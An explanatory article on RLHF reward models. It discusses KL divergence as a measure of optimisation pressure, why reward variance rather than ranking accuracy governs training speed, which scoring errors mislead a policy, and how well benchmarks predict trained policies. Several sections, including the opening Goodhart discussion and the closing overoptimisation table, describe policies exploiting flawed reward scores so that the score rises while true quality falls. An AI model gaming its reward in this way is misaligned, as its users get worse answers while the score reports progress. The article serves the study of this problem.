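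The score can also rise a lot while the divergence stays small. Suppose the reference policy gives a faulty kind of answer once in 10,000 times, and that kind scores 1,000 points more than everything else. Raising the rate to once in 100 moves the policy only 0.04 nats from the reference, much less than best-of-2, but raises the average score by almost 10 points. More generally, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed (extreme scores are not exponentially rare), policies can reach arbitrarily high average scores at arbitrarily small divergence.

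Current reward models may not have this problem. The team examined two open reward models, and their scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test, on strings of random tokens, was ambiguous. When scores are light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the gain in average score.

The same experiments also produced an opposite example, in which a policy moves far from the reference policy but scores barely higher. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that one reward model scored highly. The best they found scored 2.24, while ordinary answers averaged 0.33. The language model would write that sequence with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference policy, further than best-of-60,000 sampling, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

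### Reinforcement learning and wasted divergence

In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments, people judged PPO and best-of-n summaries to be of similar quality when their average scores were equal, but the PPO policy was further from the reference policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where they measured quality with a gold reward model, a larger reward model that stood in for the true reward. PPO's answers improved, and later got worse, at much higher KL divergence than best-of-n's.

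Best-of-n's KL divergence from the original policy grows roughly with the logarithm of n. PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that this difference arises because best-of-n always searches close to the original policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the last step produced.

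Some of that movement may be unrelated to the score. In the earlier example of dates and jokes, the random pushes on the jokes might not cancel out in any one run. If the policy went from joking half the time to joking every time, that would add 0.69 nats, slightly more than best-of-4 does, without changing any dates. Ten independent style changes of this kind would add 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 does.

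*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. With a stronger KL penalty, the model reached the same training reward at a lower divergence. It needed the most divergence when a faulty implementation failed to enforce the penalty. This is some evidence that part of the divergence in weakly penalised training was wasted, in that it didn't help the model solve problems.

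For these reasons, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise, though it gives consistent trends within one method. It can also be useful for comparing closely related algorithms. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new algorithm with PPO on summarisation and dialogue at several penalty strengths, and the two reached very similar scores at each divergence. Lambert mentions that a very large divergence can also be a sign of a bug.

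### Other measures

Optimisation pressure can also be measured by the reward model's score, which training directly increases. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward model's scores against the ordinary reward model's scores, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike than they did when plotted against KL divergence. For the same ordinary score, PPO's gold score was lower at first but eventually reached a higher peak. Reward models use different scales, so a two-point gain on one can't be compared directly with a two-point gain on another.

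Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, takes the meaning of words into account. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes it and gives the example of a model describing a picture of a small cat. The reference policy mostly answers "cat", one new policy mostly answers "kitten" and another mostly answers "table". KL divergence compares the probabilities of each word separately, so it doesn't reflect that "kitten" is the smaller change. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where movement between related words counts for less than movement between unrelated ones.

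In experiments by Na and colleagues, training with this distance as the penalty produced better answers than training with a KL penalty. It would also penalise some harmless changes of wording less. But it compares the policies one token at a time, so a paraphrase that puts the same ideas in a different order can still look like a large change. A move from a true statement to a false one in similar words could add very little to the distance. Na and colleagues also tested it as a penalty, not as a measure of how far a policy has exploited the score.

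## Why a correct ranking can still teach slowly

In the three-answer example, a reward model that ranked only one pair in three correctly still produced a good first training step. Conversely, a reward model can rank every pair correctly and barely change the policy, because the policy gradient depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order.

The same answers A, B and C have probabilities of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1% and true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. A new reward model that scored them 0.99, 1.00 and 0 would rank all three pairs correctly. But the average score would be 0.993, so B's advantage would be only 0.007, and the push on its logit would be 0.399 × 0.007, or about 0.003. Training on the true reward would give a push of about 0.240, which is about 86 times as large. One step on the true reward would raise B's probability from 39.9% to 51.7%, while one step on the new scores would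 raise it only to 40.0%.

Such a small gap can be accurate. If people chose B over A 50.25% of the time, a well-fitted reward model would score B just 0.01 higher, and slow learning would fairly reflect their choices. The small gap is more of a problem if B is much better and the reward model still scores the two almost equally.

### Accuracy and reward variance

With r for the score and r* for the true reward, accuracy (the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order) is

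$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(y)-r(y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))\big]$$

The result depends on where the pairs come from. On-policy accuracy uses pairs that the policy generated, and off-policy accuracy uses pairs from elsewhere, such as a public benchmark.

Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

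Here r̄ is the policy's average score. The second form shows that the variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn at random. This variance differs from the noise in a gradient estimate, which people also call variance.

| Scores for A, B and C | Accuracy | Reward variance | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 (the true reward) | 100% | 0.242 | +0.240 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 33% | 0.246 | +0.239 |
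| 0.99, 1.00, 0 | 100% | 0.001 | +0.003 |
| 0.01, 0, 1 | 0% | 0.001 | −0.003 |

Neither property determines the other. Each score in the last row is 1 minus the corresponding compressed score, which reverses the order of every pair but leaves the variance unchanged.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A policy that wrote C 40% of the time, and A and B 30% each, would have a reward variance of 0.24 under the compressed scores and would quickly learn to avoid C. The policy in the example hardly ever writes C, so the one large gap in the scores contributes little to its learning.

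### Why low variance slows training

Without the KL penalty, the policy gradient is the average of each answer's advantage times ∇ ln π. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the length of such an average:

$$\|\nabla J\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)]} \; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\|\nabla \ln \pi(y)\|^2\big]}$$

If the variance is close to zero, so is the gradient, whatever the ranking.

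This alone doesn't prove that training is slow, because a gradient that starts small could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it can't grow quickly enough to matter. When the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient stays small for a long time. Their first theorem gives a minimum time t for raising the average reward by any chosen amount:

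$$t \ge \frac{c}{(\text{average reward variance})^{1/3}}$$

The average is over the training prompts, and the variance is measured on the initial policy. The number c depends on the size of the desired gain, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The theorem covers gains in either the score or the true reward, with or without a KL penalty.

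Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold, but the actual delay can be much longer. In the three-answer example, compressing the scores divides the variance by about 240, which raises this minimum only about sixfold. But it also makes the gap between A and B 100 times smaller, so training needs roughly 100 times as many steps for the same gain. Low variance guarantees slow training, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast training, let alone training in a useful direction.

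### Slow with a perfect ranking, fast with a terrible one

The second theorem compares two reward models. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers. The first reward model ranks them all correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The second gives a score of 1 to a single very good answer and low scores to the other 999, which it ranks in reverse order. The second model ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Yet the true reward rises faster under the second model, and Razin and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large.

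The inaccurate reward model works because it is right about the one answer that matters for the gain, whereas accuracy counts all pairs equally. It is fast only if the policy already writes that answer fairly often, because the guaranteed time is inversely proportional to the answer's initial probability. For an answer that appears once in a billion, the inaccurate model is fast only relative to the accurate one. The full theorem covers almost any two accuracies, so an accurate reward model can also be fast, and accuracy alone doesn't determine the speed.

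A third theorem shows that which reward model is better can depend on the policy. For example, suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, Y and Z. One reward model gives Y a score of 1 and everything else −1, while another does the same for Z. A policy that often writes Y but almost never Z will learn quickly from the first model. The second model gives nearly all of that policy's answers the same score, so it provides almost no gradient. The opposite is true for a policy that often writes Z but almost never Y. The theorem compares policies with the same average true reward, so the result isn't due to one policy starting out better.

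All three theorems assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients, not estimates from samples. The first applies to ordinary networks that write token by token, but the second and third assume a tabular policy, in which every answer has its own logit, as in the three-answer example, so they leave out generalisation between similar answers. The first theorem doesn't rule out that a network could become so much more sensitive to its weights during training that the low variance no longer slowed learning, so experiments have to show whether this happens.

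### The main experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that had already been through supervised training. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with ranked answers. They used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the gold reward model and relabelled all the comparisons with it.

The team trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. On-policy comparisons, which are between answers that the initial policy wrote, made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the mixtures, and the rest used UltraFeedback's own answers. A sixth reward model was a compressed copy of the gold model. On half of the prompts, the team multiplied its scores by 0.001, which left every ranking intact.

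| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy data | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy data | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

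To put the reward models on a common scale, the team divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten to each of 500 prompts. Each model's scores then have a total variance of 1. Part of this comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, called the reward variance, and the rest from differences between prompts. For the gold model, the reward variance is only about a quarter of the total. The other three quarters can't help training, because training compares answers to the same prompt.

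The team then trained the policy with RLOO, using two answers per prompt, and ran each setting three times. The gold reward rose much more slowly with the compressed model than with the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, for reasons covered in a later section.

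After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of reward variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, at −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy.

These figures are less conclusive than they look. The rank correlations published with them can only have come from six reward models, and one of the six was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, which makes accuracy look like a poor predictor. The five trained models rank in the same order by reward variance as by on-policy accuracy, so they can't show which of the two matters. The evidence for a separate effect of variance comes from the compressed model and the run on the gold reward.

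The correlation was also weaker in three further experiments with the smaller Pythia-1B, which varied the supervised training data and the gold model. Reward variance had correlations of 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39 with the gain in gold reward, while the combined measure had correlations of 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73. The lowest figures come from a setting where the five trained reward models all had variances between 0.69 and 0.76, which left little difference between them to correlate with the gain.

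Variance predicted the gain in the training score better, with a correlation of 0.98 in the main experiment. Part of that correlation comes from the units, because if two policies improve by the same number of percentiles, the one whose reward model spreads its scores further apart shows the larger gain.

Later work with more reward models supports the narrower claim that accuracy is a poor guide on its own. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, trained each of four small policies against 13 reward models. Neither ordinary accuracy nor any of several variants that account for an error's likely harm had a correlation above 0.4 with the gain in gold reward, and some correlations were negative.

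Razin and colleagues found that accurate reward models usually did better on a different measure, reaching a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. The compressed model needed many steps but caused little divergence that didn't raise the gold reward. A developer short of computing time therefore has more reason to want high variance, while one with a tight limit on divergence has more reason to want accuracy.

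### High variance and poor accuracy

The same study also used four public reward models, which show the opposite failure. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy tested but was the least accurate on the policies' own answers. The results for Pythia-2.8B were as follows.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Gain in training score | Gain in gold reward |
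|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.419 | 72.0% | 0.331 | 0.140 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.518 | 73.5% | 0.288 | 0.167 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.527 | 74.1% | 0.384 | 0.131 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.540 | 64.3% | 0.583 | 0.094 |

Training against RM-Gemma-2B raised its own score the most and the gold reward the least. It gave the answers widely spaced scores, but too often ranked them in the wrong order.

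The best reward model also differed between policies, as the third theorem allows. For a version of Llama-3.2-1B that had only supervised training on UltraFeedback, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain in gold reward, 0.320, compared with 0.278 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. For Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did better, with a gain of 0.124 compared with 0.097 for RM-Tulu-V2-8B. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scores 90.9 on RewardBench, a public test of reward-model accuracy, and RM-Tulu-V2-8B scores 74.5. A developer who chose between them by RewardBench score would therefore have picked the worse one for the first policy.

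### The earlier "accuracy paradox"

The idea that the most accurate reward model may not be the best is older than this theory. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to factual questions. Their reward models, based on the Longformer network, judged relevance, factuality or completeness. The team stopped reward-model training at different points, which gave accuracies from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness. They reported that the language models did best when trained with moderately accurate reward models.

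The evidence that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate one is weak. Other reward models scored the trained policies, and their accuracy was only 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. The most accurate reward models used in training were almost as accurate as these scoring models, so small differences between the policies may reflect scoring errors. The published settings also list only one random seed. When many moderately accurate reward models are compared with the single most accurate one, one of the moderate ones will often score highest by chance.

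The study doesn't establish reward variance as the explanation either. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best language model gave more variable scores during training than the most accurate reward model did, but for factuality its scores varied less. Chen and colleagues attributed their results to overfitting caused by very accurate reward models. The results fit the claim that accuracy doesn't determine the outcome, and they are a reason to test it. They don't show that moderate accuracy is better in general, and the later theory doesn't imply that it is.

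### Would rescaling the scores help?

Multiplying all the scores by a constant may not fix the problem of small gaps, even though a factor of 10 makes the reward variance 100 times as large. Razin and colleagues had already put the reward models on a common scale, and in preliminary runs they found that further scaling didn't change the pattern. Their explanation is that when the variance is low, noise may dominate the gradient estimated from samples, and scaling amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Their optimiser, Adam, may be another reason, because it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are, which largely cancels a constant factor.

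With Pythia-1B, they also tried a different normalisation that gave every reward model the same average reward variance at the start. The correlation between the original variance and the gain in gold reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28, and the correlation for the combined measure fell from 0.89 to 0.81. Multiplying all the scores by one constant can't repair the compressed model, because only half of its prompts have compressed scores. A constant large enough to restore those would make the scores on the other half enormous.

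GRPO is a more serious test of the objection because it rescales each prompt's scores separately, dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the essential difference from RLOO. The division works very well in the three-answer example, because about 99% of groups of eight answers contain no C, and in those groups scores of 0.99 and 1.00 give exactly the same advantages as scores of 1 and 2. The division should also largely undo the compression in the main experiment, because that compression multiplied all the scores on a prompt by the same factor.

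Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with the four public reward models but not with the compressed one. For every policy, RM-Gemma-2B again produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest gain in gold reward. For Pythia-1B, the gain in gold reward ranged from 0.067 with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B to 0.131 with GRM-Gemma-2-2B. For the Llama model with only supervised training, all four gains were between 0.27 and 0.29, too close to separate. So the choice of reward model can still matter under GRPO, but these runs don't show whether GRPO would overcome the slow learning caused by compressed scores in a perfectly accurate reward model.

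Dividing by a small standard deviation can amplify a reward model's errors. Suppose half of the answers A and B end with a joke, and the reward model wrongly adds 0.02 for it, twice the gap between A and B. Without the division, this prompt would have little influence on training compared with prompts whose answers clearly differ. Dividing gives it equal influence, and the language model learns from it mainly to tell jokes.

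*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument more generally by treating each score as a true utility plus noise. When the scores are close together and noisy, the division magnifies tiny differences. In an experiment with a Bradley-Terry style reward model, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the answers. Where rewards were sparse and free of noise, removing it made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related limit for training from samples. Under GRPO's division, the minimum error of a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance, unless the noise term in the formula is zero.

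Rescaling can therefore restore the size of the push when the small gaps are reliable. When they aren't, training needs more reliable information about which answer is better. Razin and colleagues suggest drawing more answers per prompt, which reduces sampling noise, and training reward models to leave larger margins between answers. They regard the best way to raise reward variance as an open question.

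*ReDit* (2025) cites their theory and adds random noise to rewards that can take only a few values. It reports faster training and better results. But noise that averages to zero leaves each answer's expected reward unchanged, so it can't change the average update in a plain policy gradient. If the method works, it is probably for another reason, perhaps how the noise interacts with sampling or with GRPO's division.

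### Why best-of-n is exempt

Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. With n = 4, it returns B about 87% of the time whether the scores are 1, 2 and 0 or 0.99, 1.00 and 0.

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Such a model orders the n answers exactly as the true reward does, so the highest-scoring answer is the best of those drawn. Best-of-n also involves no training that could be slow, but the software has to draw and score n answers every time someone uses the language model.

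The exemption applies only to compressed scores, and a wrong ranking can still do damage. With the faulty scores of 1, 2 and 4, best-of-n returns C whenever C is among the answers drawn, which happens 0.4% of the time at n = 4 and 64% at n = 1,024.

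## Which scoring errors mislead a policy

Two reward models with the same accuracy can train very different policies, because accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on training. A harmful error shifts probability toward bad answers or delays training. A benign error has almost no effect, and a beneficial error helps the policy reach the best answer sooner than correct scores would.

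The table gives an example of each, for policies with three possible answers. Each cell lists the best answer first. The last two columns show how many training steps it takes for the best answer to reach a probability of 90%. The steps are the same size as in the earlier three-answer example.

| Error | Starting probabilities | True rewards | Scores | Steps with correct scores | Steps with the error |
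|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 50%, 25%, 25% | 1, −0.5, −1 | 1, −1, −0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Beneficial | 1%, 50%, 49% | 1, 0.8, −1 | 1, −1, −1 | about 17,000 | about 40 |
| Harmful | 1%, 50%, 49% | 1, −1, −1 | 1, 0.8, −1 | about 40 | about 17,000 |

In all three examples, the reward model ranks the best answer above the other two and gets the remaining pair wrong, so its accuracy is 67%. (A pair counts as wrong if the scores are tied and the true rewards are not, or the reverse.)

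### Errors that make little difference

The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and infinitely small steps, with no KL penalty. Each answer y has a fixed list of features, φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of those features with the weights that training changes. The logit then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$$

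The first term is the push from the earlier example, multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. The second is the spillover from other answers, which occurs because raising one answer also raises others with similar features. The examples in the table have no spillover.

An answer that scores below the policy's starting average has a negative advantage, and it stays negative because the average never falls in this kind of training. Errors on such answers are therefore usually benign. In the benign example, the reward model swaps the scores of two poor answers, but both lose probability either way. After one step, the average true reward rises by 0.27 instead of 0.28.

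There are two exceptions. If the best answer gets a low score, training pushes the policy away from it. If a poor answer closely resembles high-scoring ones, training that makes those answers more likely can also make the poor one more likely, despite its low score.

Errors on answers that the starting policy almost never gives are also benign, at least for a while. Answer C in the earlier example was one such case, and Shang and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the scores differ from the true rewards only on a set of answers Z, and compare a policy trained on the scores with one trained on the true rewards. After training time T, the probabilities that the two policies give to any group of answers differ by at most

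$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{10B^2T}\, \pi_0(Z)$$

Here Δ is the largest error, B is the length of the longest feature vector and π₀(Z) is the starting probability of Z. The proof assumes exact gradients, so the result doesn't depend on the policy failing to sample those answers.

But the limit grows quickly with time. If Z starts at one in a billion, Δ is 2 and B is 1, the difference is at most 0.002 percentage points at T = 1 (one step in the table). At T = 2 the limit is 49 points, which guarantees very little. Rare errors can come to dominate the policy's behaviour under strong optimisation pressure, as the next section explains.

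### The pull of mediocre answers

In the beneficial example, the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a mediocre one has 0.8. With correct scores, their advantages are similar, at 1.08 and 0.88. But the mediocre answer is 50 times as common, so one step raises its logit by 0.44 and the best answer's by only 0.011. The mediocre answer's probability rises from 50% to 71%, while the best answer's falls from 1% to 0.92%. Soon nearly all of the policy's answers are the mediocre one, so their scores hardly vary and learning almost stops.

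If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer has a positive advantage, and the policy moves straight toward it. Training with the correct scores is slower, even though their reward variance is about twenty times higher at the start, because that variance collapses once the policy has settled on the mediocre answer.

Whether such an error helps depends on how long training lasts. After 20 steps, training on the correct scores has raised the average true reward from −0.08 to about 0.77, while training on the mistaken scores has barely changed it. A developer who stops there gets a better policy from the correct scores, though still a mediocre one.

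Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer's starting probability, p, is low enough. The time to get close to the best reward is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with correct scores, and at most proportional to 1/p with the error. The theorem assumes answers with unrelated features and applies only to a narrow range of starting policies. For true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the mediocre answer must start at a probability of 92% to 96% and the best answer below about one in a million. The table shows that the delay also appears outside these conditions.

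The effect of rewarding a mediocre answer depends on how similar it is to the best one. If their features point in opposing directions, making the mediocre answer more likely makes the best one even less likely, and the policy may never reach it. If their features are similar, learning the mediocre answer can help the policy reach the best one, so giving the mediocre answer a low score may do harm. Real answers often have a lot in common, so a developer can't assume that marking down mediocre ones will help.

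In the harmful example, two answers are equally bad, but one of them scores 0.8. Over 20 steps, the average score rises from −0.08 to about 0.77, while the average true reward falls slightly, from −0.98 to nearly −1. The best answer still has the highest score, so enough training would lead the policy to it. If the bad answer outscored the best one, further training would only make the policy worse.

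Shang and colleagues also looked for this kind of stalling in real language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to meet two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb or including exactly 13 numbers. If the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints taught the model both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Partial credit quickly taught both constraints in some other pairs of unequal difficulty, so a difference in starting probability doesn't always cause a stall.

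### An accuracy measure that forgives benign errors

A natural next step is to count only the errors likely to do harm. The harm-aware accuracy that Shang and colleagues propose forgives a wrong ranking if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average, which they estimate from ten answers per prompt. A comparison between a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ counts as correct if

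$$r(y^-) < \max\{\, r(y^+),\ \bar r \,\}$$

The tests used the 13 reward models and four small policies from the previous section, with RLOO training on UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the gold reward model. The harm-aware measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but still poorly. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rank correlation was 0.29 for the harm-aware measure and 0.14 for ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

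The results for one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, show that these measures can fail to predict how a reward model will affect a policy. It ranked 82.8% of the test pairs correctly. For the policy OLMo-2-1B, it produced the largest gain in gold reward of the 13 reward models, at 0.281. For Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered the gold reward by 1.945, while each of the other 12 raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. A GPT judge preferred the resulting Llama model's answers to the original model's only 0.9% of the time. Yet harm-aware accuracy was nearly the same for both policies, at 85.4% for OLMo and 85.0% for Llama.

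The test pairs used answers stored in UltraFeedback, not answers from the policies, so ordinary accuracy was identical for all four policies and couldn't have predicted that one would collapse while another did well. Rankings also omit the size of the gaps between scores. In the harmful example, the best answer scores 1 and a bad one 0.8, although their true rewards are 1 and −1. Their order is correct, so ranking them doesn't reveal the fault.

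These weak correlations depend on the choice of gold reward model. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and the gain for Llama-3.2-1B rose from −0.11 to 0.76 when Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B replaced ArmoRM as the gold model. Part of this increase comes from the five reward models in the same series as the new gold model, which produced the five largest gains. Among the other eight, the correlation was still about 0.5.

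### How well benchmarks predict trained policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, and several teams have trained policies to check whether this works. The best evidence that it does comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different leading reward model.

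The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the chosen answer and another became the rejected one, and the team trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the starting model.

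Accuracy on 16,038 human preferences from the same site best predicted the Arena results, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team gave most weight to each reward model's weaker categories, which fits the idea that a policy can exploit any weak spot. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team compared many measures, so the best of them probably looks better than it is. The conditions also favoured accuracy. Most training prompts came from the same pool of Arena votes as the test, and the same kind of voter judged the trained models. Training used a fixed set of answers from the starting model, so the policy never wrote new ones that the reward model could misjudge. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may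 require different qualities in a reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested accuracy under both best-of-n and PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. For best-of-n, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that has had only supervised training. Their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven sets of tasks. *RM-Bench* (2024) had reported the same kind of link for code and mathematics. Accuracy should matter most under best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

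The PPO results were different. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model against 17 reward models and averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tasks. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, so the benchmark could identify poor reward models. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average from 54.1 to about 60. The team reported the best checkpoint from each run, which may have hidden differences that appear with longer training.

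Some reward models with high benchmark scores helped the policy little or not at all. Policy performance dropped most when the reward model and the policy started from different models, for instance when a reward model built on Llama Instruct trained the Tulu policy. It also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from the policy. Scores on other benchmarks also correlated well with best-of-n performance but only weakly with PPO performance. The experiments don't show why a shared starting model helps.

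Later work is consistent with this but adds limited evidence. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. All of its rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the study ranked only six reward models. If so, the 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

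*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On one benchmark, the correlation with the trained policies' performance was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for a score that also checks the reasons. The accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. Checking reasons still makes sense, because a reward model that prefers a correct answer for its length gets that comparison right but will mislead a policy that starts writing long wrong answers.

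### Why other models' answers are a poor test

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives extra points to answers that end with an offer of further help. If 1% of a benchmark's answers end that way, only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the fault can lower accuracy by at most two points. If the policy ends half of its answers that way, the fault affects half of all pairs the policy produces, and training will make such endings more common. Conversely, a reward model may lose many points on a benchmark for misjudging rude answers that a polite policy never writes.

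The answers in RewardBench 2 come from 20 other models or from people. To produce some of the wrong answers, the team told a model to insert subtle factual errors, or altered the prompt so that the answer would miss the point. A policy's own mistakes may look different from these. Of the five reward models that Razin and colleagues trained, the most accurate on other models' answers was the least accurate on the policy's own answers.

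Reward models with higher benchmark scores can even produce smaller gains. Shang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their 13 reward models on RewardBench 2, using ArmoRM to judge which answers were better. For OLMo-2-1B, the most accurate reward model, at 73.9%, produced the smallest gain in gold reward, and the least accurate, at 38.7%, produced the second largest. In the published results, the rank correlation between accuracy and gain across all 13 was −0.89. For Llama-3.2-3B it was weaker, at −0.24.

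A better test would use the prompts planned for training. It would need several answers to each prompt from the policy itself to estimate the average and spread of the scores. People or a trusted checker should grade the answers as well as rank them, because grades can reveal a bad answer that the reward model scores almost as high as the best. Reporting results by category would show weak spots that an average hides.

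Frick and colleagues built part of such a test from problems with checkable answers. Their benchmark has 32 answers to each problem, all from the same model, and it tracks how often the answer that the reward model scores highest is correct as the number of answers to choose from grows. On one set of coding problems, the highest-scoring answer was eventually correct less often for many reward models as that number grew, which a test on random pairs would not have shown. The team considers choosing from 32 answers comparable to the pressure of PPO, but it produces a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats, about a quarter of the useful range of reinforcement learning in OpenAI's summarisation experiments.

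Best-of-n cannot replace a training run either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several ways of training a reward model, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and a larger reward model as the gold standard. Three of the methods did about equally well under best-of-n, but two of them soon made the policy worse under PPO.

Even a test on the policy's own answers becomes outdated as the policy changes. *EvoRS* (2026) therefore argues for evaluating reward models on answers the policy writes during training as well as on a fixed set. This requires grading new answers repeatedly, and the results apply to only one policy, so a public leaderboard can't provide them. As a less laborious compromise, Malik and colleagues suggest that developers copy the training method of the top-ranked reward model, starting from their own model and using their own prompts,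 rather than download the reward model itself.

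## Why the score keeps rising after quality falls

Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the score still rises while the true reward falls. In the three-answer example, it begins once the optimisation pressure is strong enough. Answers A, B and C start with probabilities of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%. Their scores are 1, 2 and 4, and their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The table shows the result of exponential tilting, which gives the exact optimum of KL-penalised training, at six strengths. The strength is 1/β, so a weaker penalty means a higher strength, and a strength of 0 means no training.

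| Strength | A | B | C | Average score | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 35% | 64% | 1.2% | 1.67 | 1.62 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 24% | 72% | 3.6% | 1.83 | 1.69 | 0.34 |
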